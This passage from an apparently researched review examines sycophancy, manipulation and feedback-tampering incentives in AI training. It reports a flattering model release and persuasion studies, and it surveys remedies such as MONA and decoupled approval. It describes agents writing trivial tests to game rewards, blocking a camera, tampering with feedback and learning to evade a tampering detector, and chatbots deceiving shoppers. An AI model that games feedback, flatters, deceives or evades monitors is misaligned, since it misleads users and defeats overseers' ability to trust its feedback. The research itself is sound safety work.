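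OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy, and none of them tested for it specifically. The general evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. The company therefore used the same kind of feedback to help train the model and to help decide whether to release it, so a reply that wins an undeserved thumbs-up improves the model's results in both training and testing.

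The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals it had been monitoring. Perhaps people judged the assistant less favorably after a weekend of use than they had reply by reply, as one would expect if flattery had raised only their momentary ratings. OpenAI did not publish the ratings, so this is a guess. It also did not report whether a few days of flattery changed what people wanted from an assistant.

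### Sycophancy in current models

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence available by October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements of sycophancy for the newest models. One is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results. An automated audit ran about 4,000 investigations per model and scored sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

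Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, but a low average can't rule out flattery targeted at a small share of users. A model that scored a perfect 1 with 98% of users and the worst possible 10 with the other 2% would average only 1.18. Nothing suggests that Opus 5.5 behaves this way. The audit also doesn't show what part, if any, user ratings played in training.

A model can also be too critical. In its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test that counts only excessive praise would miss that increase.

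Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test. Wu and colleagues point out that one study put ten models under pressure from users in medical conversations and ranked them differently than an earlier test, which measured whether models abandon their answers when challenged. They also summarize a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and they affirmed more false beliefs, but their scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

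According to Wu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the accompanying experiments, people still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. A developer who trained a model on those participants' ratings would again be rewarding validation. The experiments also measured effects on the participants themselves (see "How long the effect on people lasts").

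## How long the effect on people lasts

The experiments on language models end once the person has given a rating. To learn whether the person has changed, researchers have to ask again later. Most of the studies that did so asked about beliefs, which are easier to measure than preferences.

### Measuring three times, with a control group

To test whether flattery changes writers' tastes, researchers could randomly assign writers to receive flattering replies or, as a control, plain ones. They could measure each writer's tastes before the conversation, straight after it and again some weeks later. They would ask about the reply itself and about choices unrelated to the conversation, such as who should read a new short story.

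The effect at time t is the change in the flattered group minus the change in the control group:

effect(t) = [flattered(t) − flattered(before)] − [control(t) − control(before)].

In an invented example, each writer thinks of ten future pieces and says for how many they would want frank comments.

| Average number of pieces | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattered group | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
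| Control group | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Effect of flattery | – | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Three quarters of the effect had faded after four weeks. Without the control group, only half would seem to have faded, because writers in both groups wanted slightly less criticism by then.

Asking the writers to rate the original reply again helps to interpret their choices about other work. If the rating stays high but those choices are unaffected, the writers may simply still believe the praise of that one essay. A lasting change in those choices is the best sign of a preference change, though not proof.

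If measurements are far apart, writers who got tired of the flattering assistant may not come back for the last session, which would make its effect look more durable than it was. People also remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to seem consistent, so it helps to use new examples each time.

### Mood, appetite and mistaken beliefs

The measurements are hard to interpret because a rating reflects much more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, for practical purposes, as the output of the best available method for learning how that person would currently evaluate each action. Existing methods usually assume that people are well informed and choose what they prefer, apart from some random error. Such a method doesn't represent ignorance or temptation separately, so the effects of both end up in the learned reward. It can infer, for example,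 that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who gives in to a donut after swearing off them simply prefers donuts.

Mood is usually the easiest case, since researchers can wait for it to pass. But an assistant that cheers a writer up every evening could keep ratings high for months, even though each good mood lasts only an hour. The change would look lasting if researchers measured it only during those months. They could check whether it needs constant renewal, as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories did, by measuring again after two weeks without the assistant.

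Satiety can also look like a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues mention a person who has just had breakfast and doesn't want an assistant to serve another. Similarly, a writer who has heard praise for six drafts in one day might ask for criticism of the seventh, then enjoy praise again the next morning. Researchers can avoid confusing the two by measuring people at the same point in each cycle, for example before the day's first session.

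A lasting false belief is harder to distinguish from a changed preference, because both can persist. If an assistant's flattery convinces a writer that an essay is finished, the writer may stop revising it, turn down a friend's offer to edit it and send it to a magazine. The effect has then lasted for weeks and changed choices that don't involve the assistant, even though the writer still wants a good essay.

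To test this, researchers could correct the belief by showing the writer the repeated passages, then ask again about the friend's offer. If the writer now accepts, the earlier refusal came from the false belief. If the writer agrees that the essay repeats itself but no longer cares, their taste may have changed. Philosophers and economists draw a related distinction between *derived* preferences, which depend on beliefs about what will serve some further aim, and *fundamental* ones.

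Some beliefs have no such correction. "Good writers trust their first drafts" is partly a claim about how good writers work and partly an ideal of what writing should be. Evidence about famous authors' habits might change the mind of a writer who believes this about the claim, but not about the ideal.

Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief or satiety should generally not count as changes in the reward function, but they argue that separating the two kinds of change requires value judgments. For example, if developers model beliefs separately, they must also decide how to stop a system from benefiting when it makes those beliefs less accurate. One option is to score each action as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but someone must then decide which beliefs are correct.

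Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find out what a person "truly" wants, and doubt both. Developers could try to correct people's ratings with a model of human biases, but earlier work has shown that learning those biases is impossible in general. Or they could collect ratings only from people who are calm, impartial and fully informed, but nobody is ever fully informed. Carroll and colleagues cite one philosopher who thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. They also question whether a single true reward function exists. A developer who sees ratings rise therefore usually can't tell from the ratings alone whether tastes, moods or beliefs have changed.

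### Different answers with the same goal

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a simple game to see how much people's answers change while the goal, set by the researchers, stays fixed. In the game, a delivery vehicle on a grid loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching a destination. Participants learned the scoring rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

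Two sensible measures of a path are the total points earned along it, called the *partial return*, and how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, called *regret*. These measures can rank paths differently. Within a short clip, a detour for coins may earn more points than driving straight toward a destination the vehicle hasn't reached yet, even though driving straight is the better decision.

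The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one standard or the other, each with a control group.

- They displayed each path's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, with 42 people as controls. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their choices moved significantly toward whichever number was on display.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with ten people per group. This also had a significant effect in both cases.
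- They changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly toward partial return, but only slightly. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

The experimenters had assigned the points, so there is little reason to think that anyone's underlying goal changed. The paths were the same too, but people changed how they turned the goal into an answer. This shows how far ratings can move while people's preferences stay the same, though it is not a rating shift in the sense of an output swaying its own evaluator, because the developer's interface caused the change.

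A further experiment complicates the use of unrelated choices as a test. After people had learned to judge the vehicle by partial return, the researchers gave them a different game with a spaceship and new scoring rules. Their choices again followed partial return more closely than those of the control group. Training in regret did not carry over, perhaps because it was tiring and because untrained people already judged in roughly that way. A way of judging can therefore spread to new material without any change in the person's goals. The study did not test whether the habit outlasted the session, and it had only ten people per group.

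### What one conversation can change

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that measured what people believed and what they did with their money. Its nine studies, run at Google DeepMind, included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements, then learned more about the topic and rated their view again.

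About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In one version, it was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants could donate part of a bonus to a cause, invest it using their chosen strategy or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The causes, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that yet. In the table, "changed sides" covers only people who initially leaned the other way.

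| Topic and outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplement: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplement: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Nearly half the people who only read cards about supplements changed sides. Without this control group, researchers might have attributed all the changes to the model. For investments, talking to a model had a large effect on people's beliefs and a smaller but significant effect on what they did with their money. For policies, it changed more minds than reading cards did and raised the share willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%, but the difference in donations was not significant. For supplements,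 neither version of the model had a significant effect on what people did.

A change in people's ratings is therefore a poor guide to what they will do. The results from India also suggest this. Participants there were more likely to commit money on policy and health, although fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view.

The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies about policy when it was instructed to and in 8.8% when it was not, but it changed people's minds at about the same rate either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, but the model may have used them more on people who were resisting.

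It is unclear how many of these changes were changes in preference. Someone choosing a sleeping aid may have wanted fast sleep and a clear head all along, and switched products because the model made the side effects sound unlikely. Their preference for a product would then be derived from those unchanged goals. The study also put money at stake only on the topic just discussed, so it did not test whether the conversation affected unrelated choices.

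Akbulut and colleagues took all their measurements in one session, then told participants the truth with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A follow-up a month later would therefore mostly have measured how well the explanation worked. Researchers who study harmful influence often face this problem, because they can't ethically leave people misled to see how long the effect lasts.

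### Preferring the assistant that changes you

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophantic advice come closest to measuring both sides of the problem, since they recorded what people thought of the assistant and how its advice affected them. The published article reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. According to Wu and colleagues, validating advice about interpersonal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship.

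In two of the experiments in the earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants nevertheless rated the validating assistant's responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. Training on those ratings would reward the validating advice whether or not people stayed unwilling to repair the conflict.

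The sycophantic replies in the preprint were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which suggests that the advice might work by narrowing the user's attention. If so, the effect might disappear as soon as the other person calls. It might equally become a lasting grievance, especially if the user keeps going back to the assistant for more advice. The intentions people reported after getting the advice don't show which will happen, and someone who has decided not to apologize may still want the friendship as much as before.

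A follow-up could ask participants some weeks later whether they had reconciled, whether they still thought they were right, and which kind of assistant they would choose for an unrelated problem. Only the last answer would bear directly on whether they had come to prefer validation. People who are flattered once can reveal little about what months of flattery would do. The same is true of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who saw each question once.

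### Persuasion that researchers measured again

Studies of persuasion have followed up with participants more often. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average. The effect had not shrunk when the researchers contacted participants again ten days and two months later.

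The researchers also asked about conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered, and belief in those fell as well, which suggests that the conversation did more than settle one factual dispute. But these questions were still about beliefs, and a person can stop believing that the government staged an attack without coming to want anything different from the government.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, found that the effect faded more. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. When they contacted some participants again a month later, roughly 40% of the immediate effect remained. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the main finding was that persuasion depended mostly on how much factual information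 the replies contained, rather than on personalization or model size.

Support for a policy is closer to a preference than belief in a conspiracy is, but it can also depend on beliefs. A voter who has always wanted shorter hospital waiting times might start supporting a tax after hearing that it would pay for more nurses. If persuasion worked mainly through information, many of the lasting changes may have come from changed beliefs like this voter's.

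The difference between the two studies is also a reason not to assume that effects fade at a standard rate. Costello and colleagues' participants discussed evidence they had chosen themselves for a belief they cared about, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants discussed political issues that many of them may not have thought about before. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that even the effect of seeing a fake news headline once was still present a week later.

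These results make it plausible that a persuasive reply could affect later ratings as well as its own. They don't establish how long the effect of flattery lasts, because the models in both studies gave people reasons, which they can remember and repeat, while a compliment mostly gives them a feeling. The studies also provide little evidence about gradual changes in taste, since each participant had only one or a few conversations.

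### Evaluators who become harder to please

Over longer periods, evaluators can change even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters compare replies from two unnamed models and can prefer either one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study used votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, such as dated releases that companies promise not to alter.

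They describe a vote with a simple model. If the visitor perceives the quality of the two replies as q₁ and q₂, and r is the lowest quality the visitor will accept, then

the vote is "both are bad" when max(q₁, q₂) < r.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

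Chen and colleagues could partly tell whether existing voters had become harsher or new voters were harsher to begin with, because the public records contain a scrambled identifier for each voter.

| Comparison | Change in "both are bad" votes, points per month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | +1.71 |
| Same identifier over time, seen for at least a month | +1.90 |
| Same identifier judging the same pair, more than a month apart | +2.30 |
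| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

Returning voters became harsher, so a change in who voted can't fully explain the shift. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. This is presumably because many had already used good models elsewhere, although they may also have been different kinds of people.

The identifiers come from network addresses, which weakens the evidence about individuals because several people in one office can share an address and one person can appear under several. The third comparison is also based on only 11,642 votes. Still, a changing mix of people behind each address could explain the whole result only if that mix became steadily harsher across thousands of addresses.

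The rise was nearly as large after the researchers accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, which suggests that harder questions explain little of it. For easy English questions with a single reply, the rise was 1.30 points a month. The records don't contain the prompts, so the researchers could have missed some change in what people asked.

Voters were no harsher when their previous comparison had included a stronger model, so a brief contrast doesn't explain the harsher votes. The result fits a standard that rises slowly as people get used to better replies.

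It is less clear that people's preferences changed. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start. People seem to have kept preferring the same replies but accepted fewer of them. They may have raised their minimum standard or become better at spotting mistakes, but the votes can't show which. Either would be a lasting change in the evaluator's cognitive state, but someone who notices more mistakes may still want the same things as before.

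This drift also lowers the ratings of an unchanged model, so a system would gain nothing by causing it. It is a side effect of progress across many models, but it is a serious source of error in a study of flattery. If writers rate the same flattering reply lower after two months, the flattery may have less effect on them, or they may have become harder to please in general. A control group that rates plain replies at the same two times would help distinguish these explanations. So would asking people to compare two saved replies, since comparisons on Chatbot Arena were more stable than judgments of whether a reply was good enough.

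Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would give some people stronger AI and others weaker AI for the same tasks, then have everyone judge the same saved pairs of replies. Participants would say which reply was better and whether each was acceptable, and would answer again after a delay. Having them also choose between frank and flattering help with a new task would test their tastes as well as their standards.

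## Which training changes remove which incentive

Developers can alter the training so that some changes to people's moods, beliefs or tastes stop earning reward, even if they can't tell from ratings alone whether such changes have happened. In the causal diagram, most proposed remedies remove a path that runs from the system's output, through either the current rating or later ones, to its reward.

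### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

Myopic training removes the reward for shaping later ratings, but it also removes the reward for useful effects that take time. A tutor trained this way gets no credit for a lesson that pays off next week. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to restore some of that credit. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be later, and the system receives the estimate at once, together with the step's ordinary reward:

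π(s) = the action a that maximizes r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

The overseer has to judge the action itself, not its observed results. An essay assistant could then get credit today for advice that an experienced editor expects to improve the writer's next essay, but not for the ratings the writer actually gives next month. A reply therefore gains no advantage by teaching the writer to love easy praise, unless the editor approves of it.

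In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem, and the program earned reward for the share of tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the program's reward, and the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. MONA used the same rewards but credited each step only with its own. Its models earned less reward in training, but their programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA's models had also tried writing tests with identical answers, so they had not simply failed to discover the trick.

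Writing easy tests is like teaching a writer to love praise, because both are early actions that make it easier to score well later. A second experiment varied the horizon. An agent in a gridworld earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. A myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with very noisy approval, though, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

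In MONA, the approval must not depend on outcomes. When researchers running an experiment on loan decisions based it on what happened when a frozen model finished the task, the multi-step exploit came back. A similar problem could arise with an essay assistant if the editor's approval were just a forecast of the writer's future ratings. An accurate forecast would include the high ratings of a writer who had learned to love praise, so MONA would reward the assistant in advance for changing the writer's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues describe a comparable risk with prediction markets, where traders might foresee a high reward without noticing that it comes from behavior nobody wants.

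MONA also prevents a system from learning a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems and would first try closer monitoring. They also warn that a model could pursue a long-term exploit for reasons that this training did not create.

MONA still rewards flattery if the writer is the overseer. A separate editor might be harder to sway, since the compliments are not about the editor's work. But that protection comes from changing who gives the rating, which a developer could do without MONA.

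### Scoring with earlier preferences

Another remedy lets a system plan far ahead but scores outcomes by the preferences people had before it influenced them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's preferences makes the predictions, and it stays fixed. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the new opinions no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts that score well under the user's original opinions.

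In the essay example, the preference-changing reply scored 5, and each plain reply after it scored 8. A model of the writer from before the first session would score those later replies at 6. The total over H sessions would then be 6H − 1, compared with 6H if the first reply were also plain, so changing the writer's taste would lower the total by 1 however many sessions there are.

The same model could still reward flattery. If it learned from ratings that the writer gave just after reading flattering replies, it will predict an 8 for another flattering reply. The fixed reward model in RLHF can favor flattery for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues caution that the predictions must reflect what the original user would click. They propose predicting how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it individually. This excludes the effect of earlier posts on a click, but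 not the effect of the post being clicked. To remove rating shifts, a developer would need judgments that the reply hadn't influenced.

Everitt and Hutter analyze a related method for agents whose reward function changes over time. An ordinary agent at step k maximizes

R(S_k+1; Θ_k+1) + R(S_k+2; Θ_k+2) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

so each future state S counts according to the reward function in force at that time. *Current-reward-function optimization* replaces this with

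R(S_k+1; Θ_k) + R(S_k+2; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The agent now scores its whole predicted future with its current reward function. Changing the function no longer raises the score directly, but it could change what the agent does later, and some agents take this into account. In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. An agent that anticipates its own later behavior will avoid the user, because a correction would make it stop delivering rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always follow the current function has no reason to avoid the user or to change the function itself, so it accepts the correction and delivers the diamond.

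An essay assistant of the first kind could have an incentive to protect the writer's current taste, perhaps by discouraging the writer from taking a class with a demanding teacher. The second kind has no such incentive if the reward function affects nothing else in the world. That assumption is reasonable when the reward function is a piece of software, but a writer's taste also shapes the next draft. An assistant rewarded for the quality of future drafts could therefore have an incentive to change that taste, even if the drafts are scored by the writer's current taste. If the writer currently prefers short essays, for example, the assistant could earn more reward by strengthening that preference, because the drafts would get shorter.

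Old preferences can also be a poor guide. In another case of reward lock-in, described by Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns at the start what a user called Charlie approves of. If he endorses unhealthy thought patterns then, it may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Everitt and Hutter describe a way to allow some change in a person's preferences. The agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The person could then change their mind in ways they would have anyway. But the agent might ignore a real change of mind that would not have happened under the safe policy, including one prompted by good advice.

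Carroll and colleagues propose a different test, which permits influence if every version of the person thinks the result at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

EU_θ(π) is the total that the person in cognitive state θ would expect to give policy π, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The test would let an assistant teach a writer to cut repetition if the writer would approve both before and after learning to do it. But it can be very restrictive. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, only doing nothing passes, because Bob, when unaffected by the theories, objects to any exposure to them.

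### Asking about an action the system did not take

A system can also learn from feedback on something other than its latest action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the *query*. Training uses the answer only to make the query more or less likely. The supervisor's approval already reflects an action's long-term consequences, so training uses a horizon of one step.

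Suppose the action taken has put the world in state s′, and this distorts the feedback by an amount c(s′). The agent then observes

feedback = δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of query k. Because the agent chose k independently of its action, the distortion is just as likely to be added to one query as to another. It doesn't favor any of them on average. In ordinary training, the agent asks about the action it took, so an action that inflates the feedback gets the credit.

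Suppose a calm writer would rate a plain reply 6 and a flattering reply 5, and receiving flattery adds 3 to the writer's next rating, whichever reply is being rated. Ordinary training compares 6 with 8, so it favors flattery. A decoupled system chooses the reply to be rated independently of the reply it sends. If it sends each reply half the time, both ratings rise by an average of 1.5, so the plain reply averages 7.5 and the flattering one 6.5.

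This calculation assumes that the writer can judge a query without being swayed by it. But the writer has to read a flattering reply to rate it, and reading it may add the bonus to that query alone. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback on queries about itself, and acknowledge that such actions break their assumption. They suspect that the method might still work if an agent rarely chooses such actions. Decoupling seems better suited to actions that a supervisor can judge from a description, such as deleting a file, than to replies whose wording can sway the supervisor.

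Decoupling also removes credit for changing the writer's later ratings, because training never reinforces the reply that was sent. But if the writer comes to love praise, queried replies that contain praise will score higher, and training will make praise more common.

### Tests with feedback that an agent can move

Uesato and colleagues tested their method in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or carry like any other object. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

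| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot influence | 6% | 14.8 |

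Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas Q-learning estimates each action's value. The last row shows how often the blocks moved when the agent had nothing to gain by moving them, and decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate.

All four approval methods were myopic, and myopia alone prevented most of the tampering. Without decoupling, the agents went after apples and moved a block only when their route took them next to one. They had no incentive to cross the room to tamper, but still had an incentive to do so when a block was within reach. A chatbot always has such an opportunity, because its evaluator reads every reply. Kumar and colleagues similarly expect tampering to be harder to avoid when a task requires talking to the supervisor than when it involves handling objects. Myopia may therefore help much less against flattery than it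 did in this test.

The researchers also trained a detector and penalized an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whenever the detector signaled tampering. The detector had worked on an agent trained without the penalty, but the penalized agent eventually learned to evade it by shifting the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. Penalizing replies that a model classifies as flattering could likewise teach an assistant subtler flattery.

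These tests were easier than supervising a real assistant in that the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was more reliable than a person's would be. Each result is also an average of only two training runs.

In REALab, moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading. Kumar and colleagues use the first to represent momentary errors in feedback and the second to represent permanent changes in a person's preferences. They point out that large, lasting tampering, such as replacing a rating system with one that always returns the top score, may be easier for designers to prevent in advance than a small or temporary effect, but that a system that plans ahead has a stronger incentive to attempt it. The tampering rates in the table combine the two kinds, so they don't show whether decoupling works better against one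 than the other.

### Leaving one path out of the objective

Several of these methods are special cases of a more general one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, Z. A delicate state is one for which it is hard to specify a good reward and easy to do harm by deliberate influence. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* gives an action credit only for effects on the reward that do not pass through Z. Up to a constant, the objective for action a is

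U(π, a, Z_ā).

The system trains on the total reward it would get if it took action a and then followed policy π, while Z developed as it would have after a default action ā. Influencing Z therefore can't raise its score. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a similar mixed scenario to test for that incentive.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing on a narrow path by a river blocks the short way. The agent has three possible actions.

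| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, earning a total of 10. Suppose instead that the objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates reward as if the person always stayed on the path. In that calculation, pushing the person doesn't clear the short route, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1.

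The agent can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged and then used the opening. This version earned 1.43 on average. When they scored the agents with an 11-point penalty for barging, which none of the agents had trained on, the ordinary agent got −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the partly random one 0.9.

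This method could target either rating shifts or preference changes, depending on what the developer treats as delicate. If the writer's mood while rating is delicate, the objective gives the flattering reply the score the writer would give it in the mood produced by the plain reply. That score might be 5, below the plain reply's 6. If only lasting tastes are delicate, the flattering reply still scores 8.

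This calculation needs a rating that nobody gives. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments alone can't determine the required quantities when effects extend beyond one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They can simulate how Z would develop under a trusted policy, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its starting value. A frozen preference model takes the last approach. Decoupled approval is like the first, except that the default action is a fresh draw from the system's own policy. Context swapping is a rougher version of the same idea.

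### When removing the incentive is not enough

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives on the toy news recommender from the study of population-based training. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They chose which copies of the system to duplicate based on the score each copy would have earned if its recommendations had not changed users' interests.

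Over 100 runs, this reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed them the same topics more often.

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the remaining side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that a delicate state be *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling or even being used as a mallet.

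They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people encounter influences in many directions and can think critically about them. But they also say this stability could fail if the content someone finds most interesting, given their current views, also radicalizes them. A recommender that only tried to be interesting would then radicalize its users, even though it gained nothing from the change. Proving that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one such case.

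The same condition applies to frozen preference models, current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval, because each removes an incentive but does not prevent side effects, such as a writer coming to like deserved praise more.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

A false belief can raise a rating without changing any preference, so holding preferences fixed may not prevent this. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators give a rating only after seeing what happens when they act on a system's advice. A separate model simulates the outcome without reading the system's reply, so the reply can't make the outcome look better than it is.

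The main experiments involved a shopping chatbot. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products met it. Language models played the customers during training. When they rated the chatbot before learning the outcome, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their choices fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely said two televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome said none did.

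Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
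|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The true value is −1 if the product fails the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer looking only at them would have had little reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

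The method suits this task because the outcome reveals whether the chatbot told the truth. It's harder to say what outcome would correct the claim that good writers trust their first drafts. A writer rejected by a magazine might doubt the advice or blame the editor. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations may need simulations that adapt to the context.

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can reward multi-step exploits, as it did in their loan experiment. For very capable systems, they think it will be safer to judge actions in advance and use better oversight to catch single-step tricks such as sycophancy. The shopping study doesn't settle this, because it tested a short interaction in which a false claim led directly to a bad purchase.

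### What happens during a delay

A developer might instead wait a month before asking for the rating. The effect of flattery could wear off in that time, but a new taste could also form, as in the month-long writing course. If a writer who gets the preference-changing reply comes to agree with it during the month, the ratings might be as follows:

| Reply | Rated at once | Rated a month later |
|---|---|---|
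| Plain | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering | 8 | 6 |
| Preference-changing | 5 | 8 |

The delay removes the reward for flattery but makes the preference-changing reply the highest-rated of the three. Carroll and colleagues' final reward is also retrospective and has the same weakness. They call it "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores the person's earlier preferences.

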